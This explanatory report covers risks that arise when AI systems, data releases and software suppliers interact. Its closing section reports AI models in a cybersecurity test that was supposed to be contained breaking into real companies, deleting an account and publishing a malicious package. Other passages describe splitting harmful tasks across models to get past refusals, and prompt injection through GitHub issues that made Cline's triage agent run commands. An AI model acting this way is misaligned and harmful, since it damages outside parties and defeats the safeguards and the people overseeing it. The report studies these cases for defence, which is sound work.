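In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) looked for feedback between AI systems in other areas. They constructed two hypothetical scenarios from recent research.

One scenario is an electricity grid with agents at several levels, from households to cross-border trade. Trading agents could make prices volatile by all reacting in the same way, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Different kinds of agents could together cause chaotic price movements, or develop their own ways of communicating.

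In the other scenario, which is about social welfare, assessments by different agents feed into one another until they work like a lasting social score that affects people's access to services. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, the study also describes a more general pattern in which agents learn from each other's output and the quality of information declines.

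The welfare scenario is the closest to the web loop. Suppose a housing agent rates an applicant as unreliable after one missed appointment, and a benefits agent copies the rating. A third agent would then find two bad ratings that both come from the same missed appointment. A welfare agency could check its records for this by counting how many of a person's ratings come from the same event.

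## The same people across several products

In the welfare example, the benefits agent copies the housing agent's rating, so an auditor could find the link between them. Two products can also cause harm together when neither affects the other, which leaves no link for an auditor to find. This can happen if they release information about the same person or help the same user, and someone outside both products combines their outputs.

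### Two anonymous releases that identify a patient

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) studies organisations that independently publish anonymised data about some of the same people. In its example, two hospitals in one city publish data on discharged patients. Both follow k-anonymity, a rule under which each record must match at least k − 1 others in everything except the sensitive detail, here the diagnosis. The hospitals therefore make details such as postcodes and ages less precise.

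Alice is 28 and has recently been to both hospitals. Her employer knows this and her postcode, and looks for the records that could be hers.

| Release | Records that could be Alice's | Diagnoses in those records |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (k = 4) | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second hospital (k = 6) | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (twice), cancer (twice) |
| In both lists | | AIDS |

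The employer can't determine the diagnosis from either release alone, but can from both together, because only one diagnosis appears in both lists. The example therefore meets the four-configuration test for an interaction hazard, even though each hospital's privacy officer could correctly confirm that the hospital's own release follows the rule.

Ganta and colleagues tried this on two census datasets, treating occupation as the sensitive detail. From each dataset they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately. At k = 5, the two releases together revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. The releases narrowed the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for over 60% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 95% in the second. These figures assume that an attacker can always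 tell which group of records a person belongs to. With one anonymisation method, a simple guess at the group was right only about 70% of the time.

Larger groups lower the risk but make the data less useful. In one comparison, a stricter version of the rule raised the average group from 45 people to about 450, and the combined releases still exposed many people. Ganta and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in k-anonymity, because its designers never meant it for independent releases. The hospitals would be wrong to rely on k-anonymity when other hospitals publish too.

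### A guarantee that adds up

Differential privacy limits how much published results can depend on any one person, usually by adding random noise. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely when Alice's record lists an illness as when it doesn't.

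Suppose five products each publish a result that uses Alice's data, with ε = 0.5 and independent random noise. The probability of any particular five results is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratio between that probability with and without Alice's data is at most 1.65⁵, or about 12. Equivalently, the five values of ε add up to 2.5, and e^2.5 is about 12.

This ratio also limits how much the results can shift someone's odds. Suppose the employer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is ill (odds of 1 to 9), and other people's records contain no clues about her.

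| Releases | Total ε | Odds grow at most | A 10% suspicion becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 15% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 times | 58% |

Five releases that each look strict can therefore add up to fairly weak protection. But the limit is known in advance, whereas the two hospitals' releases let the employer go from a guess to certainty even though both hospitals followed their rule. The guarantee also holds whatever else the employer knows. If the first hospital used differential privacy, it could limit what its own release adds even if the second hospital kept using k-anonymity.

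Other privacy limits may not add up like this. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a limit on how much each agent's output can reveal about that agent's private data. It shows that a chain of agents can leak significantly more than the separate limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform earlier outputs. The two devices that announced whether their message counts were odd or even would each have met such a limit even if it were zero. Those devices shared their random dummy messages, whereas each of the five products adds its own noise.

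### Who would keep the budget

Separate approval can be sound if each approval draws on a shared privacy budget. A company could set a total of ε = 2.5 for each customer, allow five products 0.5 each, and refuse a sixth until another product's share becomes available. The sixth product's reviewer would need to know how much of the budget is left, but not what the other products publish.

Inside one company, the office that controls customer data could keep this account, because it can refuse access once the budget runs out. The two hospitals share no such office. A health authority could keep an account for each patient, but it would have to know who had visited which hospital, which is itself sensitive. The authority could avoid this by giving each hospital half the budget in advance. This would protect patients who visited both, but the hospitals would add more noise than necessary for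 patients who visited only one.

No one is clearly responsible for this when the data comes from, say, a pharmacy, an insurer and a fitness app. Ganta and colleagues warned in 2008 that it was getting harder to track every organisation that publishes data about a given person. A budget also runs out, so a company that spends 0.5 every month has to stop after five months or raise the limit. Each increase weakens the protection for people whose data it has already used.

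### Agents that each reveal a little

Differential privacy works well for statistics about many people. It is much less useful for an agent that answers questions about one customer, because an answer that barely depends on that customer's data rarely helps.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested agents that each hold one harmless-looking table. In their example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that a customer named John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

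The test had 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. The researchers gave the attacking model a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case. They tested three models in turn as the defending agents.

| What the agents did before answering | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about the question | 31–39% (two of the models) | 64–76% |
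| Considered what the questioner might be trying to infer | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Shared their question histories, and let any agent veto an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

When agents shared their histories, they blocked almost as many sensitive questions as when they guessed the questioner's aim, and they interfered with fewer harmless tasks. Sharing histories works somewhat like the shared budget, because each agent can account for what the others have already revealed. One company could set this up for its own agents, but John's pharmacy and his insurer would have to show each other what people ask about him, which may be a worse breach than the one they want to prevent.

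### One user and several providers

A user can also combine harmless-looking help from several products for a harmful purpose. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They got help with every stage of recruitment, including cover letters and interview questions, and honest applicants ask for the same help. If one company's chatbot wrote the letter and another's prepared the interview answers, neither company would see the whole application.

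In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt asked whether people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. They compared single models with pairs that combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one with fewer safeguards. In a test of writing code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

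That is far more than the sum of the separate rates, so it meets the looser test for an interaction hazard. But the effect varied a lot between pairs. A different weak model succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus, which could be chance. GPT-4 judged the results, and all of these models are very old as of late 2026.

The finding still matters for approvals because even if a company tests its model carefully, finds it safe and leaves it unchanged, the result can go out of date when someone else releases a better open model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

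Brown and colleagues have since repeated the comparison with newer models, using 50 hard biosecurity questions. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered correctly about 1% of the time, because it nearly always refused. Combining it with a weak model raised the rate to 45%. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing, which on multiple-choice questions is well above 1%, so the gain is smaller than those numbers suggest. Combining models made little difference when the stronger one rarely refused. With o3-mini, the rate rose from 78% to 82%.

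Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on one cybercrime task and one weapons task. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task was in one request, 26% when spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when spread over separate sessions. At least two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

None of these experiments divided a task among competing companies' products. Jones and Brown and their colleagues mostly paired a company's model with an open one, while Isak and Dressman used separate sessions with the same model. Separate sessions are a reasonable stand-in, because another company's model would also start without knowing about the earlier requests. However, one company can later link a user's sessions, while two companies would each have only part of the record.

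### What providers could share

Isak and Dressman propose a monitor for the single-company case. For each user, it keeps a list of relevant components that models have supplied in any session, and it raises an alarm when the list covers a large enough part of a known harmful whole. This is close to checking the user's pooled capabilities against a list of minimal unsafe sets. The monitor never removes anything from the list, so later ordinary requests don't hide the components already on it. The drawback is that a long-standing customer may slowly collect many components for innocent reasons.

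Brown and colleagues also found that monitoring users works better than checking requests one at a time, although false alarms could still rise sharply. Both monitors need to know which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a provider can't link a user's accounts, monitors either miss misuse or block too many ordinary users. They add that reliably linking identities would help.

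Providers could extend such monitoring across companies by sharing signals about users, and they already share some security information. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to exchange information about model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the material shared so far includes collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The group also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

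A second exchange may follow. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats that involve agents.

The closest precedent for sharing signs of suspicious use is commercially motivated. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies are using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to collect their models' answers and use them to copy the models.

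These arrangements depend on someone first noticing a threat. The Forum's categories include information about possible attackers, so a company could presumably report a user it had caught. But if a user divides a task so that every request looks ordinary, no company has anything to report. The companies would have to pool records of ordinary requests to find such a user, and the objections to that are much stronger.

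### Privacy, competition and false alarms

Privacy rules can prevent sharing even within one company. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe how a company's business and consumer chatbots may be unable to show each other the text of an attack that one of them has detected. They propose sharing a fingerprint of the text instead:

1. Software removes names, account numbers and other personal details.
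2. A model turns the remaining text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software keeps only whether each number is positive, as a 1 or a 0.
4. It flips some of these digits at random.

Other services can compare the fingerprint with those of their own users' prompts. The random flips give each digit a differential privacy guarantee, but the limits on privacy loss add up here too. For a fingerprint of 1,000 digits, the formal limit on ε is 1,000 times the limit for one digit. Most of the practical protection therefore has to come from discarding detail in the earlier steps.

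The method is also designed for attacks with recognisable text. One request for a cover letter has much the same fingerprint as any other, so matching fingerprints wouldn't reveal a task divided between chatbots. Companies would need to match users instead, but a shared record of what each person asks every chatbot would create the same risk as the hospitals' releases, on a larger scale.

Replacing names with codes would protect people less than it once did. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used language models to match accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. With 99% of the proposed matches correct, this method found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an earlier method. On a harder task, linking Reddit users across film forums, it found only 2.8%.

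Competition law is another obstacle, because the companies that would share signals are rivals. According to an article in ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, an alliance for AI security could become a front for an illegal cartel. Shared user records could show each company who its rivals' customers are, and a joint list of banned users could shut someone out of most of the market. One safeguard, according to the article, is that companies in the United States can ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration before they start. The Frontier Model Forum says its own sharing system protects intellectual property and complies with competition law, but that system covers only a narrow set of security information. The Forum also acknowledges that uncertainty about what the law allows may discourage companies from sharing.

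False alarms would be a problem even if the law allowed this monitoring. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a company's 10 million users splits a harmful task across several products. A monitor that catches 90% of these misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 900 misusers and 100,000 ordinary users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

If companies also block users whom other companies have flagged, mistakes spread. Someone who uses six chatbots, each with an independent 1% chance of flagging them wrongly, has about a 6% chance of losing access to all six. A company that receives a flag might also watch that user more closely and raise its own flag, which would look like independent confirmation.

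Companies could limit the damage by sharing a flag only after an employee has confirmed the misuse. This would spare most ordinary users, but the employee would need a suspicious case to review, and a task split carefully across companies might not look suspicious at any of them.

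## Shared software suppliers and shared models

Two deployments can also fail together because both depend on the same supplier. A company that approves a product also accepts its suppliers, often without examining them, and those suppliers can change after the approval. The sales software company Clari/Salesloft added three subprocessors (outside companies that handle customers' data on its behalf) between February and May 2026, according to its security notices page, *Trust Center*. One of them, 1Mind, also works on the company's website chatbot, Drift. A customer that approved Drift in January has therefore had 1Mind in its supply chain since 30 May, even if no one there read the notice.

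Separate approvals also hide how many deployments rely on one supplier. Suppose 20 deployments each depend on a supplier with a 1% chance of releasing a harmful update in any year. Each reviewer records the same 1%, whether the deployments have 20 independent suppliers or share one.

| | 20 independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that each reviewer records | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deployments hit per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
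| Chance that at least one is hit | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 are hit | Practically zero | 1% |

When deployments share a supplier, failures are less frequent but much larger. Under the four-configuration test, a harmful update counts as an ordinary defect because it would harm each deployment even without the others. But separate reviews don't show how many deployments would fail at once, which matters most if one of them is supposed to back up or check another.

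### SolarWinds and the versions nobody had certified

Network managers use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor servers, routers and applications. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) certified a version of it for government use in February 2019, after it passed every part of the evaluation (CCN, *Certification Report*, 2019). That August, the US Defense Department added the same suite to its list of approved products (SolarWinds, 2019).

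The certificate came with 32 conditions on how to install and configure the software. One was to turn off update checks, because an update could install a version that nobody had evaluated. CCN also confirmed that SolarWinds had procedures for fixing flaws, but the fixed product would be an unevaluated version too. Customers therefore had to choose between staying within the certificate and getting the latest security fixes.

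Attackers then used the updates to get into customers' networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from the US government's audit office (GAO), identifies the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds found that they had been inside its systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, so they had access by about January 2019, before either approval. They later hid a backdoor in versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020.

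| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CCN's certification | Orion Platform 2017.3.5 in a fixed configuration | The backdoor was in versions 2019.4 and 2020.2 |
| Defense Department approval | Orion Suite v3.0, the suite that CCN had certified | The backdoor came in later versions |
| Any review of the source code | The code that SolarWinds' programmers wrote | The attackers added theirs during the automated build, which turns source code into a finished program |
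| Digital signature | Whether the software came from SolarWinds | SolarWinds had signed the altered versions itself |

The signature correctly showed that the software came from SolarWinds. SolarWinds says that in March 2021 it revoked the certificate used to make those signatures.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access. The attackers pursued only a few of the rest. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure, although it says US government estimates are consistent with its own. The number of victims was small mostly because the attackers' aim was espionage. Someone who wanted to cause disruption could have harmed far more customers through the same update.

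The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first altered release. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three.

### The access tokens behind a website chatbot

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. Drift held an access token for Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer support records. An access token is a credential that lets one program use another without a person logging in. Cloudflare (2025) reports that attackers used such a token to copy the text of its support cases.

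The theft began further up the supply chain. According to Clari/Salesloft, the security firm Mandiant found that someone had accessed Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The attackers then got into Drift's cloud systems and took tokens belonging to its customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

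Drift had probably passed at least one outside review. It was listed in Salesforce's app marketplace, and Salesforce's *How the AppExchange Security Review Works* requires a security review for listing. Salesforce describes this review as "black-box" and "time-limited", and warns suppliers that it may not find every type of problem. According to Salesforce's *ISVforce Guide*, the company does not guarantee an app's security, even after a review, and customers have to evaluate apps themselves.

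A customer would have had trouble evaluating this risk. Salesloft had acquired Drift only the year before, as The Record notes, and a company that approved Drift before the acquisition had no reason to examine Salesloft or its GitHub account. According to Larsen and colleagues, no flaw in Salesforce's core platform caused the theft. The platform received valid tokens and released the data they permitted.

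None of these accounts attributes the exposure to the chatbot's language model. Any program with the same tokens would have exposed the same data, so the case provides little evidence about how AI systems behave. It matters for AI approvals because a reviewer could easily have treated Drift as a low-risk tool for talking to website visitors, even though it also had standing access to customer records.

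The harm also reached companies that had never chosen Drift. Customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them and saw no sign of misuse. The final export, on 17 August, took just over three minutes. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected, and its customers found out on 2 September.

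Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. But Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop. Larsen and colleagues soon found that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The response also affected other deployments. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, although investigators had found no malicious activity there. Clari/Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working, and that the deal-summary agent would use data from the last synchronisation. Old data may be acceptable for a few days, but if a customer cancelled an order in the meantime, the summary would still include it. A reviewer who had approved that agent assuming its data was current would have had to revisit the approval.

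### Cline's issue-sorting agent

At Cline, which makes a coding agent, a language model was itself part of the weakness. In December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort the problem reports on its public GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could file a report, and that instructions in a report could get Claude to run commands.

The sorting agent could read Cline's code and write to problem reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. A separate release process published new versions each night, but both could use the same cache, a store of files that speeds up repeated jobs. An outsider who took control of the sorting agent could tamper with files in the cache, and the release process would then use those files while it had access to the publishing credentials.

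Losing those credentials is close to a strict interaction hazard:

- With neither system running, outsiders had no route to the credentials.
- With only the sorting agent, an outsider could run commands but couldn't reach the credentials.
- With only the release process, an outsider had no way to tamper with the cache through a problem report.
- With both, an outsider could get the credentials.

The sorting agent itself also had a defect, because it let strangers run commands. A reviewer might still have rated that defect as minor because the agent had limited permissions. Cline could have broken the link by changing either system. It eventually changed both, removing the sorting agent and no longer using the cache in any process that handles publishing credentials.

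The security researcher Adnan Khan had warned Cline on 1 January 2026, but the company didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and the exposed one still worked. The management page they checked showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

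The altered version of Cline also installed the consumer agent OpenClaw. Cline considers the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker made no other significant changes. But for an employer that had approved only Cline, the update installed a second, unapproved agent on the same computer.

### Reviewers that share a model

Deployments can also share a language model, even when one is meant to check the other. Suppose a company adds two AI reviewers to examine B's payments before they go out, and each misses 5% of faulty payments. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of faulty payments get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 5% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

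For anything in between,

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 is what independent errors would give, and a correlation of 1 means that their misses always coincide.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both miss | Out of 10,000 faults | Chance that the second reviewer misses a fault the first has missed |
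|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 73 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 168 | 33.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of faults that get past both reviewers. Testing the reviewers separately can't detect this, because each catches 95% of faults in every row of the table. The company has to give both reviewers the same known faults and count how many both miss. With 1,000 planted faults, independent reviewers would both miss two or three on average, while reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 would both miss about 17.

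A second reviewer bought from another company may still go wrong on the same cases as the first. In the harder of So and colleagues' password tests, models from different companies each went wrong in at least 28 of 35 runs. If all the models faced the same 35 cases, any two of them must have both gone wrong in at least 21. The researchers designed those cases to mislead, so the overlap in ordinary work is probably smaller.

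Models from one supplier can also behave very differently, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Wang and colleagues' tests. A company therefore can't tell from the suppliers' names how closely two models' behaviour is correlated. Druck and Smith found that models favour pages based on their own answers, which is some reason to avoid having a model review its own work, although choosing sources is a different task from finding faults.

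Reviewers can also make the same errors because they see the same information. If both see only A's note about the supplier's new bank account, neither can tell that the account number came from an outsider, whichever models they use. Giving one of them the original email might help more than changing its model. SolarWinds applies the same principle by giving its three build environments separate credentials, which makes it harder for one attack to corrupt all three.

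A supplier can also change the model itself. If 20 deployments use the same model, an update puts the test results for every pair of them in doubt. Controls may also stop working because, as Reid and colleagues point out, some ways of overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not last. If the supplier offers fixed versions, a company can stay on the old one until it has retested its deployments. It then faces the same choice as Orion's customers, because waiting also delays any improvements in the new version.

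### Lists of components

Many software companies keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in their products along with their versions, their suppliers and the other components they need. If someone finds a fault in one component, a company can search its lists to see which products contain that component. After the Orion attack, for instance, SolarWinds (2021) named three affected builds, and a customer with an up-to-date list could have quickly checked whether it had one.

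Such a list is much less useful for discovering an attack. The backdoor was inside SolarWinds' own component, so a list would have shown the expected product, version and supplier. Cline's altered package differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added installation command. That command fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, so a list of the files in the package would not have included OpenClaw. Cline now attaches a signed record to each release that links it to a particular version of the source code and run of the release process, and a customer could notice if that record were missing.

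An equivalent list for AI deployments would have to cover access and stored state as well as software, because all three affect what an agent can do.

| Part of the deployment | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, and who decides when to update | Two payment reviewers run on the same model |
| Instructions and stored state | Versions of prompts and skills, and who can write to each file or memory | A writes the notes that B reads |
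| Connections | Each outside system, what the credential permits, and who stores it | Drift held tokens for its customers' Salesforce data |
| Suppliers | Owners and subprocessors, with start dates | Salesloft acquired Drift, and later added 1Mind |
| Build and release | Every system that can alter or publish the product | Cline's sorting agent and release process had access to one cache |
| Approval | The version and configuration that the reviewer examined | CCN examined Orion 2017.3.5 with update checks turned off |

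One objection to these lists is that they show what is present but not what interacts. In Spera's model, they would supply the capabilities but not the rules for combining them. The Cline case supports this objection. Cline explains that GitHub lets every automated process in a project use the shared cache, even one that doesn't explicitly use caching. A list compiled from the sorting agent's own settings could therefore have left out the cache, the one item that connected the agent to the release process.

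Lists can still narrow the search if a company looks for entries that several deployments have in common. Suppose 20 deployments share five files or accounts, and four deployments use each one. Each shared item connects six pairs, so at most 30 of the 190 pairs need a closer look. If all 20 also use the same model, every pair has something in common, but a shared model doesn't carry an outsider's text from one deployment to another. The company can use planted faults to check for errors that deployments share, and run the pair tests only on deployments that share files, accounts or credentials. This method would have picked out A and B, because both can access the notes, but it would miss two products connected only by a public web page or by a person who uses both.

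A customer's list is also incomplete when a supplier keeps its own systems private. Cloudflare could have recorded that Drift held a token for its support data, but it probably couldn't have recorded who had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. A customer can still limit the damage from risks it can't see. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the credentials for its outside services every week. This shortens the time a stolen token works, although attackers who are still inside the supplier's systems may be able to steal the new one too.

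## Approvals that rely on another party's system

Some approvals are sound only while another party's system works. B's reviewer might accept a weak check on payments because the company's mail provider filters out most fraud. The company doesn't control the filter, and the provider doesn't know that B relies on it. Engineers in aviation and other fields faced this problem long before AI agents existed and have found ways to approve parts whose safety depends on their surroundings.

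### Systems with many owners

In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, a 1998 paper, the systems engineer Mark Maier set out what distinguishes a system of systems, meaning a whole made of parts that different owners run and change independently. Engineers usually list five traits from Maier's work:

| Trait | Meaning | Example from AI deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Each part is useful by itself | A summarises mail whether or not B is running |
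| Managerial independence | Each part has an owner who runs it for the owner's own purposes | Salesloft ran Drift, while Salesforce ran the platform that held Cloudflare's records |
| Evolutionary development | Owners keep adding, changing and removing parts | Clari/Salesloft added subprocessors after customers had approved Drift |
| Emergent behaviour | The whole does things that no part does alone | Several web pages seem to confirm one chatbot's mistake |
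| Geographic distribution | The parts are far apart and mainly exchange information | A search tool retrieves a blog post from another country |

Maier treated the first two as decisive. A car engine has many parts that affect each other in complicated ways, but one manufacturer can change any of them. When the parts have independent owners, nobody can order a change to the whole, and most of the remaining design work is deciding how the parts communicate. Maier also warned that a team can misjudge which kind of system it has. A team that thinks it controls parts it doesn't will make plans it can't carry out.

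A company that runs both A and B can direct them centrally, which Maier called a directed system. A customer and its supplier have to cooperate by agreement, which he called a collaborative system. The loop of chatbots, blogs and search tools has no manager and no agreed purpose, so it is a virtual system in his terms.

### Two safeguards over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. The units on two aircraft coordinate, so one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart too.

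Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2004 report:

- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- 36 seconds before, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated the order to the Tupolev's crew, who kept descending.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

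Both safeguards had official acceptance, and either one could probably have prevented the collision alone.

| Configuration | Likely course of events | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | Both aircraft stay at 36,000 feet | Yes |
| Only the controller | The Tupolev descends and passes about 1,100 feet below the Boeing | No |
| Only TCAS | The Tupolev climbs and the Boeing descends | No |
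| Both | Both aircraft descend | Yes |

The strict four-configuration test would not count this as an interaction hazard, because the collision also happens when neither safeguard is running. The two safeguards cancelled each other out. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the result with both safeguards running to the result with each one alone. Two AI deployments could fail in the same way. If one paid overdue invoices by a faster route to keep suppliers happy, it would bypass C's hold and release payments to recently changed accounts.

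Crews had no clear rule about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The BFU found the regulations and manuals on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's operating manual treated controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the main protection, with TCAS as an addition. The controller had no display of TCAS orders and missed the Boeing crew's radio message about theirs. Other causes were that the controller noticed the conflict late, was working alone at two workstations, and had lost some warning functions and telephone lines to maintenance work.

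The conflict between the two safeguards was already known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb, and the other crew followed TCAS and also descended. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets international aviation rules, stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller gives the opposite order. The rule settled the conflict without changing either safeguard, but only a body with authority over all the airlines could make it.

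### Approving a part on written assumptions

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicle a part will go into. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier and the carmaker divide the work roughly as follows:

1. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, including the part's purpose, the safety requirements it must meet, and what the rest of the design will do.
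2. The supplier develops and tests the part on those assumptions, and hands them over with the part.
3. The carmaker checks each assumption against the actual vehicle.
4. If an assumption is false, someone has to change the part, change the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

A chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. If a carmaker's design has no such circuit, the supplier's test results may still be correct, but they don't show that the chip is safe in that car.

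Aviation has a similar approach for computers that run several aircraft functions at once. Under DO-297, guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2005, an authority can accept a computer module first, then the applications that run on it, then the complete computer system, and finally its installation in an aircraft. The module's acceptance applies within a declared "usage domain", the range of conditions in which its maker has shown that it meets its requirements. A manufacturer can reuse the acceptance in another aircraft but still has to show that the module works there. Changing a module or an application also requires assessing what the change affects.

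This method could have prevented the payment fraud. B's approval could have included the line "only employees write to the notes", along with the name of the person responsible for checking it and a list of events that require a new check. One such event would be giving another deployment permission to write to the notes, which the approval of A did. B's reviewer wouldn't have needed to foresee A in particular.

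The method has two weaknesses when the parts have different owners. A carmaker assembles the whole car, so it has a reason to check its suppliers' assumptions and the information to do so, but in a collaborative system each owner may expect another to do the checking. An assumption can also become false without anyone changing an approved part. The standards require a new assessment after changes, but that only works if whoever makes a change knows that it matters to someone else.

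### Anthropic's tests in a contractor's environment

Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic tests whether it can carry out cyberattacks. In one common test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released products, because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing without them is safe only in a properly contained environment.

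Some of the environments came from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected. Neither company noticed until late July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

Anthropic first found three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth from January, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

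| Model | Runs | Outcome | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and in one run deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
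| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
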